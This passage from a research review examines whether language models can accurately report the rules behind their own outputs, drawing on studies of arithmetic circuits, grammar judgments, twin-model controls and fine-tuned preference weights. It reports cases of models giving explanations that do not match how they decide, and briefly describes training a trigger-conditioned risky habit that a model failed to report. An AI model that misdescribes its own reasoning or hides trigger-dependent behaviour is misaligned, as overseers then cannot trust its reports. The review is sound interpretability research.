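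| There is no single rule | Not by itself | Only if one mechanism applies it | It could improve the model's summary |

More than one of these explanations may be true, even of the same rule. Li and colleagues' results suggest that lack of practice is part of the problem for models, but training could also have created a connection that was missing before.

The evidence on whether larger models report their rules better is mixed. Atkinson and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All of them learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to accurately report the weights they had learned to use for those choices.

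*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their answers helped other models predict the original models' answers to altered versions of the same questions. Explanations from every model helped, raising prediction accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Weak models gave less useful explanations, but above a modest level of ability, usefulness had no consistent relationship with model size.

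These gains also count against the conclusion that models cannot report how they decide. But an explanation can help an outsider predict a model's behaviour without being grounded in how the model decides, and some of the explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma about whether to swerve, a model changed its choice when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, contrary to its explanation.

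### The addition example

The best support for the claim that models hold their rules as speakers do comes from arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Two processes run side by side:

- One estimates the size of the sum and finds that it is near 92.
- The other looks at the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum must end in 5.

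The model's answer is 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got this, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two processes.

The reply correctly describes the method children learn at school, but the model had used a different one. Lévi-Strauss would probably have called the reply a secondary elaboration. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to do something in one way and to explain it in another. Training adjusts the network until it gets sums right by whatever method works, but the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts. Some small networks trained only on addition do learn to carry, and the same reply would be true of them.

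The part of the network that adds 6 and 9 also comes close to meeting Davies's criterion for a tacit rule, because it helps produce answers in many settings. For example, Claude used it to work out the last digit of the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Claude therefore relied on a general component that it did not mention when asked for its method, much as speakers do when they form plurals.

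This is one question put to one model from 2024, and the researchers' method gives them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Claude may also have taken the question as a request for a method that can be checked, which is often what people want when they ask "how did you get that?" about a sum.

Even if models and speakers have the same kind of rule, they may not face the same obstacle to reporting it. Atkinson and colleagues changed how well a model could report its preferences by changing which layers they trained, so a model's access to a rule can depend on where it stores the rule. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, is therefore too general when it says that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs.

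### Models have read the grammar books

The most important difference between speakers and models is that a model's training texts include grammar books. A model could learn to follow the plural rule from the plurals in its texts and to state the rule from the grammar books, with no connection between the two abilities. It would then resemble Lévi-Strauss's scholar, whose knowledge of grammar is separate from her speech.

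Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes avoided this problem by writing new material for *Large linguistic models* (2023), a study they later extended to newer models. They gave four models 120 problems, and three linguistics graduate students marked the answers. Thirty problems used invented languages, each with 40 words and one sound rule. In one language, sounds such as f, v and z become long between vowels, as in *affo*, *uvvilis* and *pozzija*. The prompt named the sounds to look at, and the models had to state the rule.

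OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, correctly stated where the rule applied in 19 of the 30 languages. None of the other three models did so in more than four. GPT-4 answered that the sounds in *affo* and similar words become long before unstressed vowels, though the words had no stress marks.

The other problems concerned English sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can be about a medical cast or about expelling a woman. The models had to diagram each meaning. The students accepted o1's diagrams for 63% of the ambiguous sentences and the other models' diagrams for at most 33%.

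Because the languages were new, o1 cannot have memorised their rules. But the prompt contained all the words, so o1 was like a linguist studying a foreign language and not reporting a rule it followed itself. The English sentences come closer to testing a model's knowledge of its own grammar, but syntax textbooks would have helped with those. Beguš and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether models can use their own knowledge of a language to analyse their own grammar.

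In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) tested models on languages that differ greatly in how much people have written in and about them. They turned a database of 192 features in 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as how many consonants a language has. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 37%, which is better than guessing (23%) but worse than always choosing the most common answer (54%).

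In a sample of 100 languages, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 25% for Maricopa to about 70% for English and Hebrew, and it rose strongly with a language's presence online. We would expect this if models answer from descriptions they have read. But a language with many descriptions usually also has plenty of ordinary text, from which a model can learn to use the language, so the result doesn't show which kind of text helped.

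A better clue is whether models do well on the grammatical topics that people write about most. Arčon and colleagues roughly estimated how much people write about each feature from its number of Google results. GPT-4o did better in the areas of grammar with more results (a correlation of 0.72), as did Gemma-3-27B (0.57). For Llama-3.3-70B the correlation was only 0.05, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

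A model can also learn a rule from a description and then use it. *LingGym* (2025) asks models to fill in a missing word in languages with little written material. According to Arčon and colleagues, the models did only slightly better than chance unaided but improved when the prompt included grammatical information. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) builds on the work of Beguš and colleagues by asking models to apply a stated rule, such as putting an English sentence into object-subject-verb order. Knowing a rule is therefore not always as separate from using it in models as Lévi-Strauss thought it was in scholars.

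### Stating a rule without following it

*Speaking of Language* (2026) suggests that tasks requiring models to both state and apply a rule may be especially hard for them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared the two abilities. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time.

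The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. When deciding whether something was an example, the models were wrong about 28% of the time. The researchers report this as a 55% failure rate, on a scale where guessing would count as 100%.

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote words that did not rhyme, and seemed to recognise this when asked. Speakers have the opposite problem with grammar, because they can apply rules that they cannot state.

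Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a person who could define a concept would not fail in this way. They support this with examples, but they did not give people the same test. Teachers, however, often meet pupils who can recite a definition but not use it.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also tests whether models are consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and was later asked which of the two it had produced. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models that reason in writing before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong, since DeepSeek-R1 was no better than most other models at using the concepts it had defined.

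Newer reasoning models can still apply a rule inconsistently. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), models had to work out a rule and apply it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one case in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. If such a model solved one case and then stated the right rule, we might wrongly conclude that it followed that rule in general.

### How much a correct statement proves

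When a model states a rule correctly, the statement may come from its own rule or from its training texts. How strongly the statement supports the first possibility depends on this ratio:

P(correct statement | it comes from the model's own rule) ÷ P(correct statement | it comes from training texts)

Suppose a model would state the English plural rule correctly with 95% probability if it were reporting its own rule, and with 90% probability if it were not. A correct statement then multiplies the odds that the model is reporting its own rule by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. For an arbitrary rule that is in no book, the second probability might be only 5%. If the first were still 95%, a correct statement would multiply the odds by 19.

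Models' other self-reports have the same problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the type of network most language models use, without examining its own architecture, because its developers trained it to say so. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore counts a report as introspection only if the state it describes helped cause the report.

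Textbook knowledge also changes what the argument from speakers should predict. A model with no access to its own rule can still describe that rule correctly by repeating a textbook. Its lack of access will show only when its rule differs from the textbook rule, as it did when Claude added 36 and 59.

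## Language models asked about their own grammar

Researchers can compare answers about grammar with behaviour more easily in a language model than in a speaker, because they can read the model's probabilities directly. Since 2023 they have asked models to judge sentences and checked the answers against those probabilities. Large models now judge most English sentences well, but the best-controlled study found no evidence that a model's judgments depend on its own probabilities in particular. People are good at judging sentences but bad at stating the rules, and almost all of this work tests models only on judging sentences.

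### Why researchers compare pairs of sentences

A model's probability for a sentence depends on what the sentence means as well as on whether it is grammatical. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", probably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

Hu and colleagues treat each sentence as an attempt to express a message. Suppose writers make a mistake with a small probability ε, and there are K different mistakes they could make. Then, roughly:

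P(grammatical sentence) = P(message) × (1 − ε)

P(same sentence with one mistake) = P(message) × (1 − ε) × ε ÷ K

Dividing one by the other cancels the probability of the message and leaves K ÷ ε. If ε is 1 in 100 and K is 10, "The moon emerges" should be 1,000 times as probable as "The moon emerge". But if messages about one moon are 10,000 times as common as messages about several, "The moon emerge" will be ten times as probable as "The moons emerge". A minimal pair works because its two sentences differ only in grammar and express nearly the same message.

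Evelina Leivada and other critics object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a pair of sentences to compare does not have the same ability. Hu and colleagues reply that even in a model that has learned the grammar perfectly, we should not expect a single cut-off in probability to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because some messages are much rarer than others. This is a good defence of comparing pairs, but it does not show that a model can judge a single sentence as people can.

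### Asking instead of measuring

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the probabilities that models assign to words with the models' answers to questions about those words. For example, they could give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and see whether *are* was more probable than *is*. Or they could quote the same words and ask "What word is most likely to come next?" A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give each word the same probability both times.

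One study tested six models on four tasks: predicting a word, choosing between two words, judging one sentence, and choosing between two sentences. The probabilities the models assigned to words and sentences nearly always gave better results than their answers to direct questions. The models also judged grammar better when they saw both sentences of a pair than when they saw one at a time. Their answers correlated more weakly with the probabilities as the questions became less like ordinary word prediction.

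Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that the model lacks the grammar. They suggested treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance, in Chomsky's sense. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that models have no such distinction, because more time lets a person correct a slip but does not help a model. Hu and Levy pointed out that models often do better when they write out their reasoning first, which weakens his argument.

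This distinction affects how to interpret an influential negative result. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct, repeating each question ten times. The sentences tested eight patterns, including adjective order. The models were right 57% of the time, little better than guessing, and often changed their answers. They said yes to 75% of the questions, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were mostly accurate and consistent.

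A model that says yes to nearly everything may have trouble answering questions rather than trouble with grammar. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compare this to the difficulty of testing children. Infants of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, long before they can name it themselves, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank call such extra difficulties task demands. They mention an earlier study that made minimal pairs from Dentella and colleagues' material and found that comparing the probabilities of the sentences in each pair revealed knowledge that did not show up in the models' answers.

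If task demands explain the wrong answers, they should affect more capable models less. Hu and Frank tested this with 13 models of between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The gap between results from probabilities and results from questions was smaller in larger models, although for grammar the effect was barely statistically significant, and two of the five model families stayed close to chance when asked questions. For word prediction, the gap also shrank during one model's training.

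Later models have improved on the low scores of 2023. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Explain-then-Process* that GPT-4o answered almost perfectly on many of the 67 patterns in BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs. But accurate answers do not show how a model learned which sentences are grammatical. It could have learned this from its own use of language or, as with stated rules, from textbooks.

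### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a test of privileged access, though not for grammar, in which a second model serves as the outside observer. One comparison used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from the company Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The researchers recorded how Llama responded to many prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence to complete.
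2. They fine-tuned Llama to answer questions about those responses, such as "What is the second character of your output?"
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer the same questions about Llama.
4. They asked both models about Llama's responses to new kinds of prompts.

They then exchanged the roles of the two models. Each model predicted itself better than the other model could.

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Correct predictions by the model itself | Correct predictions by the other model |
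|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

More training examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions about Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not train it to answer questions about the change, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out what it would write and then read off the second character.

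The ability was narrow. Before the training, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer. After the training, they still could not predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

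Llama and GPT-4o also differ in many ways besides which one is the target, including their training texts and tendencies. If a model predicts others by relying on its own tendencies, it will predict itself best because no other model resembles it as closely. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to compare the model with one nearly identical to it.

### The twin control

Suppose models A and B went through the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine such things as the order of the training texts. Model C is unrelated. Researchers take 100 minimal pairs and note which sentence in each pair has the higher probability for each model. Then they ask A which sentence in each pair is better.

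A and B have the same preference on 90 pairs, and A's answers match that preference on 66 of them. On the other 10 pairs their preferences are opposite, so each of A's answers must match either its own preference or B's. A's answers should match its own preference on about 5 of these 10 pairs if it has no privileged access, and might match on 9 if it does.

| | Answers that match A's probabilities | Answers that match B's | Answers that match C's |
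|---|---|---|---|
| A has no privileged access | 66 + 5 = 71 | 66 + 5 = 71 | 55 |
| A has privileged access | 66 + 9 = 75 | 66 + 1 = 67 | 55 |

In both cases, A's answers match A's own probabilities much better than C's, so comparing A with C alone would suggest privileged access even where there is none. Distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison with the twin.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used this idea to test 21 open models from four families, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. They took 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP and 378 from examples published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each pair they calculated two difference scores. The direct score measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour the grammatical sentence, S1, over the ungrammatical one, S2:

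ΔDirect = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

The other score measures how strongly the model's answers favour S1. A typical prompt lists the two sentences as 1 and 2 and asks which is the better English sentence. Prompt p1 puts the grammatical sentence first, and prompt p2 puts it second:

ΔMeta = ½ × [(log P("1" | p1) − log P("2" | p1)) + (log P("2" | p2) − log P("1" | p2))]

For example, a model might give "1" a probability of 80% and "2" a probability of 20% after p1, then 40% and 60% after p2. With natural logarithms, the two parts are 1.39 and 0.41, so the score is 0.90. A model that gave "1" a probability of 80% in both orders would score zero, because its preference for the first position would cancel out.

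Song and colleagues worded the question in eight ways. In some versions they asked which sentence was grammatical, and in others they asked about the model itself, as in "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?"

Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with the probability method, and those with 70 billion or more did better with the question method. But the two methods often disagreed about which pairs were hard. Song and colleagues measured agreement between the methods with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found a value of about 0.25. If both methods were right on 90% of the pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on about 86.5%.

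To look for privileged access, the researchers set aside the pairs on which nearly all the models gave the same answer. On the remaining 294 pairs, they correlated each model's ΔMeta with its own ΔDirect and with every other model's. No correlation was higher than 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly better than those of unrelated models, but not significantly better than those of models in the same family.

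The closest comparison was among the OLMo models, which have 7 or 13 billion parameters. Versions of the same size learned from the same texts in a different order. Song and colleagues also gave the models four sets of 1,000 unfinished texts, each text with two possible last words. In one, Van Gogh declares his love to a woman and proposes, and the options are *marriage* and *fielder*. The table shows average correlations.

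| Material | With the model's own probabilities | With those of other OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
| Contested minimal pairs | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| All minimal pairs | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| News sentences | 0.398 | 0.395 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Random words | 0.188 | 0.180 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Song and colleagues conclude that the answers contain information about grammar, but that it does not come from privileged access. On their view, the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about language is separate from the knowledge it uses to produce sentences.

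### How strong the negative result is

The twin control removes the effect of similarity, but it also limits how large an advantage privileged access can produce. In the example above, A's advantage could not exceed 10 pairs, because the twins' preferences differed on only 10. The real twins may differ even less, because Song and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the correlation between two seed versions' direct scores from a model's perfect correlation with itself. Suppose the twins' scores correlate at 0.95 and a model's answers correlate at 0.15 with its own scores. If the answers depended on the model's own probabilities and on nothing else the twins share, their expected correlation with the twin's scores would be 0.95 × 0.15, or about 0.143. The advantage would be less than 0.01, which is very hard to detect with a handful of models.

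The only twins were the OLMo models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters. Questions began to work better than probabilities only in much larger models, so the OLMo models are not the ones most likely to have privileged access.

The comparisons among less similar models do not have these weaknesses. In them, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict, and if anything slightly worse. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the estimates for the contested pairs leaned slightly towards privileged access but were not statistically significant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the result as a failure of some smaller models, which is too narrow, since the largest model tested had 405 billion parameters. But nobody has repeated the twin control on the much stronger models of 2026.

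*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* reports a related experiment that also found no privileged access. It tested whether models could work out their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens from a model's probabilities. Models were no better at working out their own temperature than that of other models. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about whether language models have privileged access.

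String probability may also be the wrong measure to compare the answers with. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for information about grammar in the internal activity of six models. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by adding, deleting or shuffling words. Then they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the originals from the damaged copies using only the model's activity at the end of each sentence.

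The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in standard English tests better than string probability did. It was worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it mostly detected grammar rather than meaning. A probe trained only on English also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored a randomly chosen acceptable Swedish sentence higher than an unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for string probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, string probability did slightly better.

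The probe's scores correlated only weakly with string probability. So when a model's answers disagree with its probabilities, they could still depend on the internal information about grammar that the probe detected. Wang and colleagues did not mainly study answers to questions, and a probe can find information that a model never uses. Still, Song and colleagues' low correlations are evidence only against access to string probability, and models may still have access to other internal states concerned with grammar.

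### When questions work better

A model's answers are sometimes a much better guide to its grammar than its probabilities. Pasternak found this in October 2026 with his pairs of sentences that differ only in stress, which linguists call focus. The pairs include replies to questions and sentences with *only*. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to her friend, and nothing to anyone else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

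He wrote 282 minimal pairs of this kind and tested seventeen models with up to 35 billion parameters. He marked stress in eight common ways, such as capitals, italics and bold type. Every model did better than chance when judged by probabilities. The larger models that did much better on questions all belonged to Google's Gemma 4 family. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one wording of the question and 91.7% with another. Questions about one sentence at a time generally worked less well.

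The advantage appeared in a Gemma 4 model with only 12 billion parameters, so the crossover that Song and colleagues found near 70 billion depends on the models and the material.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put words in bold or capitals without a reason, which lowers the probability of both sentences and makes the difference between them less reliable. Asking the model a question avoids this problem because the unusual sentences are already in the prompt, and the model only has to choose between them. If he is right, even stranger ways of marking stress should harm the probabilities more than the answers.

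Pasternak tested this by inventing ten new markers. Each was a random string of symbols, such as colons and percent signs, placed before the stressed word and repeated in reverse after it. Every model's probabilities still beat chance, so the models had learned something more general than the usual meaning of italics. As he predicted, accuracy fell more for probabilities than for choices, even after he adjusted for the higher starting accuracy of probabilities in many models. Choosing between sentences now significantly beat probabilities in twelve combinations of model and wording, up from five.

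Pasternak points out that Song and colleagues' conclusion rests on a failure to find an effect, but he also considers what would follow if they are right. A model's answers about grammar might reflect only factual knowledge, like knowing a recipe for bread, and so reveal little about its command of the language. He proposes instead that a model has to interpret the text it receives as well as produce a reply, and may use different knowledge for each. He therefore compares questioning a model to testing comprehension and measuring its probabilities to testing production, so neither would be the only true measure of its competence.

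The comparison is reasonable, since children also understand many forms before they produce them. But his results can be explained without two kinds of knowledge. A model could use the same knowledge of stress in both tests and do worse on the probability test only because it seldom writes in bold. Even if the proposal is correct, a model asked which of two sentences it would be more likely to write may instead describe how it interprets them.

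### People without a twin control

Nobody seems to have put human judgments through the same test, so we can't yet conclude that speakers have access to their own grammar and models do not. Researchers would have to show that a speaker's judgments predict her own speech better than they predict the speech of someone with almost the same dialect and upbringing, such as a sister. They would also need a great deal of recorded speech, since they cannot read a person's probabilities.

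People might well fail, since Labov's Philadelphians rejected the kind of sentence with *anymore* that they themselves used. Their judgments would have predicted the speech of someone from another city better than their own. Morris and colleagues showed that people know their own preferences better than an observer does, but they studied choices of homes and films, and their observers were strangers.

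Linguists have had little reason to run this test. To describe the language a community shares, they do not need to know whether a speaker's judgments reflect her own grammar or her neighbours'. Dentella and colleagues found that their 80 speakers judged English accurately and consistently. Large models now do much the same on many patterns, but neither result shows that people or models have privileged access to their own grammars.

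### From judging to stating

None of these experiments tests whether a model can state the rule behind its probabilities, and stating rules is where speakers do badly.

The study by Scheinberg and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". The word *ever* needs a word such as *only* or *not* in the right position, so only the first sentence is grammatical. Claude paraphrased both sentences, which hid the difference, and then chose the wrong one.

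The researchers then had a strong model explain the relevant rule to a beginner in about 250 words, and put the explanation into the prompt before asking for a judgment. On difficult English patterns, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time with the relevant explanation and 76% with an explanation of an unrelated rule. When they gave it all the explanations together, it was right only 78% of the time. The models therefore used the content of the explanation but had trouble finding the right rule among many.

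So a model that can state a grammar rule may still fail to apply it until someone includes the rule in the prompt. Similarly, the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could define concepts that they then misused.

But the prompt named the rule and included examples of good and bad sentences, so these explanations were not reports of what the models had found in their own behaviour. The researchers also compared the models' judgments with the test's correct answers, not with the models' probabilities. No published study seems to have asked a model to state a rule of grammar and then checked the statement against that model's own probabilities.

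Such a check would be most informative where a model departs from textbook grammar. For example, people often write "The key to the cabinets are", and a model that has learned from their writing may sometimes prefer *are* too.

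## Language models asked about rules instilled by training

Researchers can train a model to follow an arbitrary rule and then ask it what the rule is. This ensures that the model is not just repeating a grammar book. The researchers also know the right answer in advance, which they do not for rules that a model learned from ordinary text. In the first such test, a model could follow simple rules but could not state any of them. Some later models can do both, and this ability seems to depend partly on where in the network the rule is stored.

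### Early tests with classification rules

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) wrote 29 kinds of rule for labelling strings of five words as true or false. Under one rule, a string was true if it contained the word "lizard". Other rules required a digit, or the same word twice. Each prompt gave the model labelled examples and a new string to label. To check that the model followed the intended rule and not a similar one, the researchers also used deceptive strings, such as one containing "parisian" when the rule required "paris".

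Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, until it correctly labelled over 90% of both ordinary and deceptive strings under ten rules. When they asked it to state the rule it was using, it was wrong all 200 times. Further training on correct statements of other rules hardly helped, and it still never correctly stated seven of the ten. The gap between applying the rules and stating them was wider than the one Ayliff found in native speakers.

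GPT-4 did much better without fine-tuning. On the three kinds of rule it applied best, it stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3 before fine-tuning. But the labelled examples were still in the prompt when the researchers asked for the rule, so GPT-4 could have inferred it from them, as any reader would. The fine-tuned GPT-3 also had the examples in its prompt, so its failure may reflect a general weakness at describing patterns rather than a special difficulty with its own rules.

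A model can also describe its own behaviour accurately while being wrong about the rule it was meant to learn. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 sets of objects such as "medium blue rectangle", with labels showing which objects fitted a hidden rule. GPT-4 had to state the rule and then label a new set. For 34 rules that combined features with words like *and*, *or* and *not*, its labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but by the end of the test it had found the true rule in only 44.1% of cases. For example, when the true rule was "blue or small", it settled on "small triangle or rectangle".

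Another 78 rules, such as "same color as another object", depended on the other objects in the set. GPT-4's final statement of the rule was never correct for any of these, but in a sample of them its labels matched the rules it stated 95.5% of the time.

Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the stated rule and the labels come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels in the same reply, so it may instead have labelled the objects by following the rule it had just written. Its results give some support to this. On the simpler rules, its accuracy late in the test was 98.7% when it only labelled objects and 93.4% when it also stated the rule, so stating a rule may have changed how it labelled them.

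The rules in the labelling task came from an earlier experiment with people, who also described what they were doing. The researchers reported that these descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying, but did not analyse the descriptions.

### Habits learned from examples

A better test trains the rule into the model and then asks about it in a new conversation, with no examples to consult. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on many choices between a risky option and a safe one, always rewarding the same kind, without saying which option was risky. They then asked the models about themselves. When asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking".

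Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this experiment and two others by Betley and colleagues with openly available models. In one of the other two, the model learned to write insecure code, and in the second it learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a certain word, such as *ring*. The researchers trained adapters, small sets of extra numbers added to a network whose original numbers stay fixed. Even with the smallest kind of adapter, in a single layer, the models described their habit correctly in all their answers about risk, 85% of those about code, and 56% to 66% of those about the word game.

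*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why this works. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices added nearly the same vector, or list of numbers, to the model's internal activity whatever the text was about. For a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". The original model, they suggest, already represents concepts like caution and uses them for many purposes. They suggest that training strengthens the concept, which changes both the model's choices and the words it uses about itself.

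If they are right, the report and the behaviour have a common cause, but a simple one. The habit of choosing the risky option can be described with one English word, a word the model could already use. Rules of grammar usually have conditions. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on a conditional habit, taking risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, it learned the habit almost perfectly but did not reliably report that its behaviour depended on a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results with the same task.

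### Random weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested rules that no single word describes. They invented 100 situations in which a character chooses between two options. Macbeth, for example, chooses between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help in guessing the weights.

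The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without letting them state a choice. This kept the models from inferring the weights from their own decisions. The table compares their reports with the weights estimated from the fine-tuned models' choices.

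| Model | Correlation before any fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on choices | After fine-tuning on reports as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first column is a control, which shows that a model could have guessed almost nothing about the weights from general knowledge. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so the improvement did not come from memorising the right answers. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models did about as well as the people Morris and colleagues tested.

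Training on reports also helped with choices the researchers had not taught the models to make, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret than the others because a model's untaught ideas about Jean Valjean presumably come from common sense. Another model might have guessed them equally well, but the researchers did not check this. The training may have taught the models to express common sense as numbers, which would raise the correlation without giving them better access to their own rules.

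How a fine-tuned model arrives at a correct report is also uncertain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes Betley and colleagues' result as requiring privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious about their own result, saying that training a model to use certain weights might, as a side effect, have disposed it to report those weights without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly distinguish a model's stored knowledge about itself from its monitoring of a decision as it happens.

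The caution is justified because the control model had never learned from the characters' choices, so it was not the equally informed outsider that a test of privileged access requires. Also, if the training created separate traces for choosing and reporting, the reports would be faithful but not grounded. Finding out whether this happened requires looking inside the model, which outside researchers cannot do with GPT-4o.

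### One character's weights

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with models whose internals they could examine, mainly Qwen3-32B. In one prompt, they ask which of two hotels Prometheus would prefer. The following example uses those hotels, with made-up weights and ranges, to show how the researchers use choices to measure faithfulness.

The researchers begin by drawing five random weights and rescaling them so that the largest, ignoring its sign, is 100. Prometheus, for example, might get 50 for distance from the city centre, −20 for room size, 30 for guest rating, −100 for noise and 70 for age. He likes quiet, old hotels far from the centre. To compare two hotels, the researchers divide the difference in each attribute by that attribute's range, which puts miles and decibels on the same scale, and multiply the result by the attribute's weight.

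| Attribute (range) | Hotel A | Hotel B | (A − B) ÷ range | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (0 to 10 miles) | 2.8 | 4.9 | −0.21 | 50 | −10.5 |
| Room size (200 to 600 square feet) | 458 | 428 | 0.075 | −20 | −1.5 |
| Guest rating (1 to 5 stars) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.225 | 30 | 6.75 |
| Noise (30 to 70 decibels) | 37 | 46 | −0.225 | −100 | 22.5 |
| Age (0 to 50 years) | 0 | 2 | −0.04 | 70 | −2.8 |

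The contributions add up to 14.45. The total is positive, mainly because A is quieter, so the correct answer is A. The training example contains only the two hotels and the letter A.

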